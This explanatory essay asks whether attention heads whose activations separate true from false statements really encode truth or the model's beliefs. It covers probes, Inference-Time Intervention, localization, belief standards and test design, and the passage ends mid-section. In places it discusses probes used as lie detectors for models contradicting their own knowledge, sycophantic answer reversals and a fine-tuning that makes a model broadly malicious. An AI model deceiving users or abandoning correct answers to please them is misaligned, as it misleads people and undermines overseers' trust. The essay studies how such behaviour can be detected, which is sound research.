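# Do attention heads that separate true from false statements encode truth?

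## Attention heads, probes and the discovery of truthful heads

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text by predicting one small piece at a time. For each prediction, a model computes many intermediate numbers, which anyone with access to its internals can record. In 2023 a group at Harvard reported that the numbers produced by certain attention heads, which are components of the model, differ between true and false statements regularly enough for a very simple classifier to tell the two apart. Researchers now often call these components truthful heads.

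True and false statements also differ in wording, in topic and in how often people repeat them. A classifier can exploit any of these differences, so its success with a head's activations doesn't establish that the head represents truth, or even what the model treats as true, despite the name "truthful head". If these heads did represent either one, engineers could consult them whenever they doubted a model's written answer. Showing that they do takes further evidence, and identifying what kind requires some idea of how the heads work.

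### What an attention head does

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it up through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. This running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Any vector the model computes along the way is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses those scores to choose the next token.

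*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream at any depth as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all layers so far. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

Each layer contains a set of attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that processes each position separately. The heads are the parts that move information between positions. For every token up to and including the current one, a head computes a short vector from the residual stream. It then takes a weighted average of these vectors, with weights that depend on how well each token matches the current one. Finally it expands the average to the full width of the residual stream and adds it in at the current position. All the heads in a layer do this in parallel, and their contributions simply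 add up. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, the Harvard study, write it like this:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_l^h \, \mathrm{Att}_l^h(P_l^h x_l)$$

Here $x_l$ is the residual stream entering layer $l$, and $H$ is the number of heads in the layer. The matrix $P_l^h$ compresses the stream into the small space of head $h$, $\mathrm{Att}$ brings in information from other tokens, and $Q_l^h$ maps the result back to full width. (This $Q$ is an output matrix and has nothing to do with the "queries" of the usual attention notation. The equation also leaves out the MLP, which adds its own vector afterwards.)

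The Harvard study used LLaMA-7B, the smallest of the models Meta introduced in *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023). It has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 in total. Its residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide, and each head works with 128. Li and colleagues use "a head's activation" to mean those 128 numbers, taken after $\mathrm{Att}$ is applied and before $Q$ is.

Because heads mainly move information, a head whose output separates true from false statements may have computed the difference itself or copied it from a position where earlier layers had computed it.

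### Reading activations and changing them

Lincroft and colleagues divide techniques for studying a model's internals into observational ones, which read an activation without altering it, and interventional ones, which alter it and measure the effect on the output.

The main observational tool here is the probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear version as a way to study what the intermediate layers of a neural network contribute. A researcher collects activations for examples with known labels, say true and false, and fits a classifier of the form

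$$p(x) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\langle \theta, x \rangle)$$

The probe multiplies each number in the activation $x$ by a weight, adds up the products, and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The weights $\theta$ define a direction in activation space, and when the labels are true and false, it is natural to call this a truth direction. The researcher then tests the probe on examples it has not seen. High accuracy means that the label can be decoded from the activation. It does not show whether the model uses this information, because the probe is not part of the model and no later layer has to respond to the direction it found.

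Ablation is the crudest intervention and the closest to a brain lesion. The researcher replaces a component's output with zeros and checks what the model can no longer do. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider it slightly more principled to use the component's average output over a dataset, since zero is not a special value for the model. Neither method isolates a particular piece of information. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in", its activations encode that the sentence is in English, that it concerns a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Removing an activation disrupts the model if any of these facts mattered.

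Activation patching is more selective. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one activation with the saved one. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark, because the prompts differ only in which landmark they name. Copying from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would test for language instead. Copying an activation from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying from the corrupted run into the intact one tests whether it is necessary to maintain that behaviour. The two tests can identify different components.

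Steering means adding a chosen vector to an activation while the model runs, to push its output in a particular direction. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) steered attention heads to make models less likely to abandon a correct answer when the user objects. The rate of such reversals fell from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama 3.2 and from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma-3. Their experiments also show that accurate probes don't guarantee effective steering, so the two need separate tests. Probes on Gemma-3's MLP outputs reached 97.3% accuracy, but steering the MLPs along the probes' directions left the model slightly less accurate after a challenge than it was without steering.

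### The test questions

Looking for truth in a model's heads requires statements with known truth values. Li and colleagues took theirs from *TruthfulQA*, a benchmark by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) with 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote every question to elicit what they call an imitative falsehood, a false answer that a model is likely to give because people often write it. For example, when asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, answered that you may develop arthritis.

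Lin and colleagues designed the question set to be adversarial. They tried draft questions on the largest GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They used that experience to write 380 more that they expected some people and models to get wrong, without testing these first. The best model they evaluated was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. Within a model family, larger models generally did worse, as one would expect if the errors come from learning human text too well.

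Two scoring rules affect all later work built on the benchmark. First, a claim counts as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so a statement that holds only within a tradition such as astrology counts as false. Second, an answer counts as truthful as long as it asserts nothing false. A model that answered "No comment" to every question would therefore get a perfect score for truthfulness, which is why Lin and colleagues also rate answers for informativeness.

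The labels are decent but not perfect. An outside validator disagreed with the reference answers on 7 of 100 sampled questions, and Lin and colleagues marked 6% of the human participant's answers as false. They suspect some of these disagreements were mistakes by the validator or the participant.

### Finding the heads

Li and colleagues observed that a model can give a wrong answer in one context and the right one in another, as though it "knew" more than it said. They proposed to measure this as the gap between how often a probe on the model's activations classifies an answer correctly and how often the model writes a true answer. For LLaMA-7B they put the gap at 40%. That figure needs careful interpretation because a probe choosing between two labels gets about half of them right by guessing, while a model writing its own answer to an adversarial question has no comparable baseline from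 guessing.

To train the probes, they paired each TruthfulQA question with each of its reference answers, on average 3.2 true and 4.1 false. This gave 5,918 question-answer pairs, each labelled true or false. They ran LLaMA-7B on every pair and recorded the output of all 1,024 heads at the last token, where a head can draw on the whole question and answer. They then fitted one linear probe per head on four fifths of the pairs and measured its accuracy on the remaining fifth.

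For many heads the probe did no better than chance. Others did far better, and the best, head 18 in layer 14, reached 83.3% accuracy. The strong heads were mostly in the early to middle layers, with a few standing out in each layer. Chance is probably a little above the 50% baseline that Li and colleagues use, because there are 4.1 false answers for every 3.2 true ones, so a probe that labelled every answer false would be right about 56% of the time.

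When Li and colleagues plotted even the best head's activations along the two most informative directions, the true and false pairs overlapped heavily. The second direction, which they had forced to be perpendicular to the first, still classified better than chance, so they concluded that "truth" occupies a subspace and not just one direction. A single probe that they fitted to the outputs of all the heads at once scored 84.4%, barely more than the best head alone.

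### The intervention

The next step was to test whether pushing these heads in the "true" direction, a procedure called Inference-Time Intervention, would make the model answer more truthfully.

1. Rank all heads by the validation accuracy of their probes.
2. Keep the top $K$ and leave the rest alone.
3. For each of these heads, choose a truth direction $\theta_l^h$ and measure $\sigma_l^h$, the standard deviation of the head's activations along it.
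4. While the model writes its answer, add $\alpha$ standard deviations along that direction to the head's output, and repeat this for every new token.

If $a_l^h$ stands for a head's ordinary activation and $S_l$ for those heads of layer $l$ that are among the top $K$, the layer equation becomes

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h} Q_l^h a_l^h + \alpha \sum_{h \in S_l} \sigma_l^h \, Q_l^h \theta_l^h$$

The last term is the intervention, and the rest is the original layer. Li and colleagues tried a range of values and settled on $K = 48$, under 5% of the heads, and $\alpha = 15$. The added term is the same vector for every question and every token, and they point out that it can be written permanently into the model's bias terms. So the method never uses a head to check whether a particular sentence is true.

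The results depended on the choice of direction in step 3. One option is the probe's own weight vector, which the classifier uses to tell true from false. Another is the line from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones. LLaMA-7B started at 30.5% on a score that combines truthfulness and informativeness. Shifting activations along the probe direction raised the score to 34.8%, and shifting them along the difference of averages raised it to 42.3%. A random direction gave 31.2%. Li and colleagues used the difference of averages in their other experiments. Although their method selects heads by correlation, they concede in an appendix that the direction most correlated with truth may well not be the one that causes truthful text.

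Two further models, Alpaca and Vicuna, are versions of LLaMA-7B that other groups had trained to follow instructions. The gains there were larger:

| Model | Truthful answers | Truthful × informative | Error in predicting web text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% → 45.1% | 30.5% → 42.3% | 2.16 → 2.41 |
| Alpaca | 32.7% → 66.6% | 32.5% → 65.1% | 2.56 → 2.92 |
| Vicuna | 55.6% → 88.6% | 51.5% → 74.0% | 2.63 → 3.36 |

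The study's best-known result is the rise in Alpaca's combined score for truthfulness and informativeness from 32.5% to 65.1%. The abstract presents this as truthfulness, but the share of truthful answers alone rose from 32.7% to 66.6%. The distinction hardly matters for Alpaca, but it does for Vicuna, because dividing the combined score by the truthfulness score shows that its informativeness fell from about 93% to about 84%. All three models also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, as shown by the standard training loss in the last column.

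Increasing $\alpha$ makes the model less helpful, because it answers more and more questions with "I have no comment", as the benchmark's standard prompt tells it to do unless it is completely certain. The combined score therefore rises at first and then falls. Li and colleagues print examples of how LLaMA-7B's answers changed. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the unmodified model answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, while the steered model answered that the pieces will break, which looks like the improvement they wanted. On a question whose answer was the mystery writer Hillary Waugh, the model went from "Hillary Clinton" to "The answer is not known", which also counts as a change from false to true even though it doesn't name the writer. On another question, steering changed the correct answer, the United Arab Emirates, to the United States.

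On LLaMA-7B, putting a few worked examples in the prompt worked better than the intervention (49.5% against 43.5% on the combined score, with each method allowed to use 5% of the questions), and doing both gave 51.4%. The steered model also improved by 1.5 to 5 points on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and MMLU, with the directions from TruthfulQA left unchanged. So the directions are not entirely an artefact of one benchmark, although all of these tests are multiple-choice comparisons and GPT-4 wrote the false answers for two of them.

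As further evidence for particular heads, Li and colleagues reported that shifting all the heads gave a combined score of 35.4% at best, compared with 42.3% for a selected few. They took this to show that keeping the intervention sparse was important, but Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, later found that randomly chosen heads often steer the model just as well when the edits are optimized.

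### What the study claimed

Li and colleagues write that their findings suggest language models "may have an internal representation of the likelihood of something being true", even while producing falsehoods. Elsewhere they make a stronger claim, that the steering results suggest training gives a model a "world model of real-world truths". Their only claim about the heads is that a subset seems to play an outsized role.

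They also make "no claims about mechanistically understanding" what the intervention does inside the model, and they do not think the method comes close to guaranteeing truthful answers. They emphasize that TruthfulQA "does not cover the full range of meanings of the word" truth, and describe their narrower target as avoiding common human misconceptions. The probes may not be detecting even that, since many of the true reference answers share stock phrases such as "nothing in particular happens", which a classifier could pick up instead.

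Later work uses the same method but applies the word "truth" more loosely. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, call the validation accuracy of a head's probe its "Truth Score" and hypothesize that certain heads specialize in encoding "context-faithful information". By truth they mean agreement with a text or image given to the model, whereas Lin and colleagues meant literal truth about the world. Their main finding is that these scores persist when developers adapt a model to new uses. The scores of language models and the image-reading models built on them correlate at 0.77 to 0.98 when the probing data are comparable, while the correlation between the unrelated models Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B is close to zero.

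Choi and colleagues interpret this as an inherited truthfulness trait. They also report that the adaptation barely changed the heads' weights, and if so, nearly any property of a head should survive it. The result is good evidence that probe accuracy is a stable measurement, but it does little to show what the probes are measuring.

### Why neuroscience bears on the question

Neuroscientists have long inferred what a part of the brain does from what they can decode from it and from what goes wrong when it is damaged, and they have disputed both inferences. The older inference, from damage, was central to Paul Broca's nineteenth-century work on patients who had lost their speech. His work became the model for localizationism, which Elimari and Lafargue (2020), in *Network Neuroscience and the Adapted Mind*, define as the view that mental functions are relatively independent processes, each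 belonging to a given territory of the cortex. Its traditional rival, holism, emphasizes the brain as a whole. The neurologist John Hughlings Jackson, quoted in *Modern Brain Mapping*, objected in the same century that "localization of a symptom is not localization of a function", and a modern reconstruction of the brain of Broca's patient Leborgne found severe damage to the fibres connecting distant regions as well as to Broca's area. The more recent inference, from decoding, closely resembles probing. Researchers train a classifier on patterns of brain activity and, if it beats chance, conclude something about what the patterns represent. *Canonical template tracking* states that above-chance decoding is informative about the content of brain representations. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this principle the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false, though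 they also suggest how to repair it. Li and colleagues' ranking of heads by probe accuracy relies on much the same principle, but anyone who doubts it can change a single head in LLaMA-7B and rerun the model on the same sentence, which no neurologist could have done with Leborgne's brain.

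## What "encodes truth" would have to mean

The claim "this head encodes truth" is too vague for an experiment to settle. It doesn't specify whether the head's output varies with truth or with one of several things that usually accompany truth. "Encodes" could also mean that a probe can find the information in the head's output, that the model relies on that information, or that these heads have it and others don't.

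### What a head might be tracking

Many properties fit a probe's training labels about as well as truth does. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, by the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, lists several: being both true and easy to verify online, being both true and socially acceptable to assert, being accepted by the scientific community, and being believed by person X. A probe that had found any of these would have scored well on the datasets they examined.

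Five candidates cover most of the ground. Each comes apart from the other four on some statement:

| What the head might track | Test statement | Why it comes apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the statement is true | "The Milky Way has an even number of stars" (suppose it does) | It is true, but no model could know that and nobody asserts it |
| Whether the model takes it to be true | "The village dates from 1862", where the only web page about the village has the year wrong | It is false and almost nobody asserts it, but the model learned it as a fact |
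| Whether people commonly assert it | "Fracturing a looking-glass occasions eighty-four months of misfortune" | It is a popular superstition in words that nobody uses, and a well-informed model rejects it |
| Whether it is probable text | "Once upon a time there was a king who had three daughters" | The wording is very familiar, but nobody offers it as a fact |
| Whether the speaker is reliable | "Paris is in France", from a character whom the story has introduced as a liar | The statement passes every other test, and only the source is bad |

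The model's assessment of a claim and the probability of the text are the hardest pair to separate, because a model that has learned a claim will usually assign high probability to the words that state it. Odd wording helps separate them because it makes the text less probable without changing the claim.

The Milky Way example also shows that no head can track the truth of every statement. Either the Milky Way statement or its negation is true, but nothing in a model's training could reveal which. A head can track truth only where the model has had some evidence, so the most charitable reading of "this head tracks truth" is that the head tracks the model's assessment on topics where that assessment is mostly right.

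Some critics deny that a language model makes assessments. The essay quotes Murray Shanahan, who argues that a bare model only represents which words tend to follow which, so its internal mechanisms can't be sensitive to truth. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. An investor may care only about profit and still need accurate beliefs about companies, and a model might likewise predict text better by tracking what is true. Their reply shows that a model could track truth, and they agree that whether models do so is an empirical question.

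To test whether a probe follows truth or the model's beliefs, one needs a measure of what the model takes to be true. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses the term "default belief" for whatever a model consistently answers as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie, and checks it by sampling five answers per question. It then drops every question the assistant gets wrong. This suits its purpose of catching a model contradicting its own knowledge in role-play, but belief and truth coincide on all the remaining questions, so they can't show which of the two a probe follows. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) instead counts a statement as believed whenever the probe classifies it as true, even if it is false. This allows for false beliefs, but it defines belief by the probe's output, so that output can't be evidence that the probe detects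 belief.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tried to separate the model's own assessment from the opinions of a character it plays. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures and compared false statements the figure would have believed (for Darwin, "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves") with false statements on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. They probed the residual stream, not single heads, and scaled the scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

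Fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in each character's voice raised the probe's score for falsehoods the character would have believed by only 0.05, to 0.43. True statements that people of the period also accepted scored 0.86. Although the model talked like Darwin, the probe's scores fit the model's own assessment much better than the character's opinion. The fit is imperfect, though, because for all 15 characters, the false statements the character would have believed scored higher than those the character would have rejected.

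The 0.43 also implies a score of about 0.38 before the fine-tuning, well above the average for false statements. These statements may score higher because many people once asserted them, or because they are less obviously false than the statements used to set the scale. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or how likely a statement is to appear.

Their behavioural tests are also inconclusive. The role-playing model defended its character's false claims only 14% of the time when challenged. A deeper form of character training raised this to 62%, while the probe scores rose by only 0.12. Another kind of fine-tuning, which makes a model broadly malicious, raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28, but that model defended its claims slightly less often, at 56%. If the probe measured how firmly a model holds a claim, we would expect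 probe scores and defence rates to track each other more closely.

A head could also separate right answers from wrong ones simply by retrieving relevant evidence, without assessing anything. Choi and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this in a small comparison of six heads in LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. The three best-scoring heads attended to the parts of the image that mattered for the question, while the attention of the three worst-scoring heads depended mostly on position.

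### What it would take to localize it

Even if the content were settled, a researcher could still be claiming only that a head carries the information, or that the model uses it because of what it indicates, or that these particular heads do so and others do not. Only the last is a claim about localization, and a survey of 96 papers on where models keep knowledge, posted in August 2026, distinguishes three meanings of "localized".

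Representational localization means that a specified readout, such as a linear probe, can recover the information from a small set of units. A probe might recover it just as well from other units, so we can conclude that the information is mainly in the chosen set only if that set is clearly more informative than the rest of the model or than other sets of the same size.

Causal localization means that intervening on a small set of units changes the relevant behaviour in a specified way without damaging the model generally. Researchers who claim causal localization should say whether the units are necessary for the behaviour, sufficient for it, or both.

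Editable localization means that changing a small region of the model's own parameters can change the knowledge. The change should carry over to new phrasings and leave unrelated facts unchanged. To single out one region, a researcher also has to show that equally large changes elsewhere work less well.

Success on one of these does not guarantee success on another. In one comparison in the survey, demographic information was strongly present in a model's early layers, but its measurable influence on the output came mostly from later ones. According to the survey, no earlier work had rigorously measured all three together.

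Li and colleagues' study touches on all three. Their ranking of heads is representational evidence, their steering is causal evidence, and writing the steering vector into the model's biases would edit its parameters.

Even the representational claim can fail. *HalluTracer* (2026) reports results from one probe per head in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. The probes were trained to detect false content in the HaluEval2 dataset. Within a layer, the heads' scores typically varied by only 5% to 7% of their average. The probes' predictions correlated at 0.65 to 0.75, and by one measure the 28 or 32 heads of a layer amounted to three to six independent signals. These scores come from the training data, which makes weak probes look better than they are, and they compare heads only within a layer. Still, they look quite different from the LLaMA-7B results, where many heads scored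 at chance and a few stood out. Whether only certain heads separate true from false statements may depend on the dataset and the model.

### When a signal counts as a representation

Neuroscience has no agreed definition of "represents" that could be applied to attention heads. For *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) gave 736 neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers descriptions of brain recordings and asked how they would describe the activity. In one scenario, a brain area that responds to faces responds once to a house. The participants were unsure which activity involved representation, and they preferred causal words such as "responding". Philosophers have been more definite. *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience* (Baker, Lansdell and Kording, 2021) draws four criteria from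 the philosophical literature, and correlation with the thing represented is only the first.

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives the most detailed account of what it takes for a component of a language model to represent a property. The component's activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and an activation must be able to misrepresent the property.

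Harding defines information in the statistical sense. If $Z$ is the label (true or false) and $h$ is the activation, the information that $h$ carries about $Z$ is

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation, and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty after. A probe's average loss can't fall below the remaining uncertainty, so a low loss guarantees that the activation carries information about the label. Accuracy also gives a lower bound on that information, through Fano's inequality. A probe on the best head in LLaMA-7B classified 83.3% of answers correctly, which leaves at most 0.65 bits of uncertainty out of an initial 0.99. The head therefore carries at least about a third of a bit about the label. That figure holds only for answers like those in TruthfulQA, because the information depends on the set of inputs as well as on the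 head.

For use, Harding proposes an intervention much finer than switching a head off. The researcher edits the activation so that probes become less certain about the property in question, while probes for every other property go on giving nearly the same predictions. If $a$ is the edit, $g_Z$ a probe for truth and $g_Y$ a probe for some other property, the requirements are

$$H(g_Z(a(h))) > H(g_Z(h)) \quad \text{and} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(g_Y(h) \,\|\, g_Y(a(h))\big) \approx 0$$

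where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are. If the model's output gets worse after such an edit, the model was using the information. The first requirement has to hold for every plausible probe, because nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the activation and each probe is only a guess at it.

The second requirement guards against false positives. Harding imagines a model filling in the verb in "The man with the children ... at us". An edit meant to blur whether the nouns are singular or plural might also disrupt the model's analysis of the sentence's structure, and the model would then get the verb wrong because of the structure rather than the number. Similarly, an edit to a truthful head might also disturb topic, sentiment or familiarity of wording. Nobody can test for every other property, so Harding suggests checking those that could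 plausibly explain the result instead, and comparing the edit with random edits of the same size.

Researchers can test for misrepresentation by taking a case where the model does badly, editing the activation towards the correct label and checking whether the output improves. Harding's example is a model that rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, supposedly because it mistakes "waltzes" for a verb. If so, pushing the activation towards "noun" should make the model more likely to accept the sentence. Inference-Time Intervention doesn't run this test, because it adds the same vector whether or not the head's reading was wrong.

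Philosophers disagree about whether a state must be capable of misrepresenting to count as a representation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that on Fred Dretske's strict account, a state carries the information that something is so only if the probability that it is so, given the state, is 1. Such a state could never be wrong, so an account that allows representations to be wrong needs a looser notion of information or a further condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the misrepresentation requirement, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain a system's successes and failures.

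The condition is worth keeping for truthful heads because errors help to identify what a head represents. Suppose a head's output looks "true" for the sentence that gives the wrong founding year for the village. The head is wrong if it is supposed to represent truth, but correct if it is supposed to represent the model's assessment. We can't tell the candidates apart using statements on which they all agree. Harding adds that when two properties are so closely correlated that no edit can change one without the other, there may be no fact about which of them the activation represents.

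### Standards for belief

Harding's conditions apply to any property, including grammatical ones. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask what a representation would need to play the role of belief, so their standards are the natural test of the claim that a head tracks the model's own assessment of whether a statement is true. They propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

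Accuracy requires that the readings be mostly correct on questions that the model should be able to answer and whose answers the researcher knows. If beliefs help explain why a model performs well, most of them should be true, at least on easy questions. A head that encodes truth should therefore be mostly right about settled facts, but nobody can test it this way on free will or Keynesian economics. Restricting the test to settled facts also makes it harder to distinguish truth from the rival properties, since settled facts are mostly things that people accept and can look up. Some probes that scored well on simple statements have failed when the statements included negations.

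Coherence requires a head's outputs for related statements to be logically consistent. If its output looks "true" for "the cup is to the right of the dog", it should also look "true" for "the dog is to the left of the cup". The same measurement should also work for combined statements such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can check coherence without knowing which statements are true, but coherence alone is not enough to identify belief, because "true in the Sherlock Holmes stories" is a reasonably coherent property too. Existing probes have trouble meeting even this requirement. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that a probe's output often shifts in response to preceding sentences that should not affect a statement's truth.

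Uniformity requires that one method of reading a head work across subjects, so that the direction that separates true from false statements about cities also does so for numbers or job applicants. A head whose direction reversed between subjects would fail this standard. Herrmann and Levinstein include it partly because a belief detector is meant to be used where nobody knows the answer. They cite some weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found different truth directions for positive and negated statements about cities. Marks and Tegmark also found that probes work better at later layers as sentences become logically more complex. If these findings hold, a single head in layer 14 is a poor candidate for a uniform representation of belief, though a group of heads, with a rule for choosing which to read, might do better.

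To meet the use requirement, a model must draw on the representation as one draws on a belief. In one illustration, someone leaving the house in the rain asks the model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If a researcher changes the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false and the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence of use. This is a stronger test than asking the model whether the sentence is true, since a head might affect only the words "true" and "false". Use is also harder to test for truth than for grammatical information, because what a model does with a belief depends on its goal, and a model that aims to deceive needs accurate beliefs as much as an honest one does.

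Herrmann and Levinstein consider Harding's misrepresentation condition redundant here, because anything that assigns truth values can assign the wrong one. They leave open how beliefs should behave over time, which matters for models in conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes a probe that was fitted to Qwen2.5-7B's first answers, then frozen and applied again after the user replied. The probe's reading changed with the answer the model went on to keep. That could be a belief changing or a record of which answer the model is now committed to, and the probe's reading would be the same in either case.

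### Does Tarski's theorem rule out a truth probe?

In July 2026 the scientist Abel Jansma published an argument that would make much of this unnecessary, because it concludes that no probe can capture truth at all. Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, starts from Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language can't contain a complete truth predicate for its own sentences. English can describe a probe and its outputs, so one can give the probe this sentence:

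"The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE."

If the probe outputs TRUE, the sentence misdescribes the output, so it is false and the probe is wrong. If the probe outputs FALSE, the sentence describes the output correctly, so it is true and the probe is also wrong. Jansma concludes that no definable probe can exactly capture truth for a language rich enough to describe that probe.

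Allowing scores between 0 and 1 handles some paradoxical sentences but not others. If "This sentence is not true" has the score $x$, it should also have the score $1 - x$, and $x = 1/2$ satisfies both. But no score fits "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5". If its score is below 0.5, the sentence is true and should score 1, and otherwise it is false and should score 0. The only way to avoid this is to ban sentences that make sharp claims about scores, but English allows them.

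Jansma also tried the attack on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. A probe trained on 120 sentences classified 94% of 36 new ones correctly, and it also classified "This sentence is written in English" correctly. Its scores on the paradoxical sentences were scattered. The scatter adds little to the argument, which guarantees an error whatever the probe outputs. We would also expect scattered scores on any input so unlike the training sentences.

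The argument is sound, but it proves less than the title suggests. It shows that any probe that classifies every sentence as true or false gets at least one wrong, namely a sentence about the probe itself. Once a particular probe has been built, that sentence isn't paradoxical. The probe labels it true or false, and the sentence has the opposite truth value. A contradiction follows only if one assumes that the probe never errs.

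The modest claim, that a head tracks the model's own assessment of ordinary statements, easily survives this objection. It covers statements like "Paris is in France", not sentences that mention a probe. It also allows for errors, as any claim that meets Harding's third condition must. Most importantly, it concerns what the model takes to be true rather than what is true. Suppose the model takes Jansma's sentence to be false and the probe outputs FALSE. The sentence is then true and the model is mistaken, but the probe has read the model correctly. To refute the modest claim in the same way, one would need a model that could work out the probe's verdict on a sentence and then reliably believe the opposite.

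The argument does rule out a universal truth detector, including the extreme form of uniformity in which a single direction gives the truth value of every possible sentence. Such a direction is also impossible for a simpler reason: a model doesn't know every fact, such as the exact number of stars in the Milky Way. Jansma accepts that probes work surprisingly well in simple cases and could help detect misbehaviour in models.

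### Which evidence each claim needs

| Version of the claim | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- |
| The head carries information about truth labels | A probe beats the right baseline on new examples from the same kind of data |
| The head tracks truth on some topic, not its usual companions | The probe stays accurate on unpopular truths, popular falsehoods, odd wordings and unreliable speakers |
| The head tracks the model's own assessment | The reading follows a separate measure of what the model accepts, including its mistakes, and ignores role-play |
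| The head's output works as a belief | The readings are accurate, coherent and uniform across subjects, and changing them alters decisions that depend on the fact |
| The model uses the signal because of what it indicates | Blurring the signal while preserving other properties makes answers worse, and correcting a wrong reading makes them better |
| The information is in these heads and not others | On data that played no part in the selection, the heads beat equally large sets of other heads |
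| These heads and not others produce the behaviour | Intervening on them affects truthfulness more than matched controls do and spares other abilities |
| These heads are the place to edit | Changing their parameters works better than equally large changes elsewhere, carries over to new phrasings and leaves unrelated facts alone |
| The head gives the truth value of every possible sentence | None would be enough, because Jansma's argument rules it out |

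## Choosing statements that separate truth from its correlates

Ordinary collections of true and false sentences contain few statements that separate truth from its correlates. "Paris is in France" is true, but it also pairs words that often occur together and repeats something people often assert, while "Paris is in Japan" is false and does neither.

### A balanced test set

Negation shows the problem most clearly. Let $t$ be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let the polarity $p$ be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for one containing "not". Suppose a detector labels a sentence true when $t \times p$ is +1 and false when it is −1.

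| Sentence | $t$ | $p$ | $t \times p$ | Detector's label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 | true (right) |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −1 | false (right) |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | −1 | false (wrong) |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 | true (wrong) |

The detector gets every affirmative sentence right and every negated one wrong, so its accuracy equals the share of affirmative sentences in the test. It scores 50% on a balanced set. On a set that is 80% affirmative, it would score 80% and be mistaken for a decent truth probe.

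A model could easily contain such a signal. The product is the truth value of the sentence with the "not" removed, so the model only has to associate Paris with France.

The four sentences are chosen so that $t$, $p$ and $t \times p$ are uncorrelated. The researcher still has to report accuracy on affirmative and negated sentences separately, because a probe that scores 95% on one kind and 45% on the other averages 70%, even though it does no better than chance on half the test.

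Other properties can be crossed with truth in the same way. Each topic should supply as many true statements as false ones, and the test should use topics absent from training. To control for wording, the statements should reuse the same names. "Paris is in France", "Tokyo is in Japan", "Paris is in Japan" and "Tokyo is in France" use each name once in a true sentence and once in a false one, so a classifier that only counts words cannot beat chance.

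Familiarity is harder to balance because familiar sentences about geography are mostly true. Negation helps here too, and a commenter on the online post *How well do truth probes generalise* recommends negated statements for this purpose. For example, "The city of Beijing is not in China" is false, although "Beijing" and "China" often appear together. A more direct method is to match true and false sentences on the probability that the model assigns to them.

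Difficulty needs separate treatment because the model may get a hard statement wrong, and a probe that tracks the model's assessment will then disagree with the answer key. A good test varies the number of steps needed to check a statement while keeping the required knowledge fixed, and records whether the model gets the answer right.

### The failure on negated statements

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported that probes, small neural networks trained on a language model's activations, could separate true statements from false ones even on topics they weren't trained on. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30b, a larger version of the model in the Harvard study. The probes correctly classified 81% to 83% of statements about scientific facts, depending on the layer.

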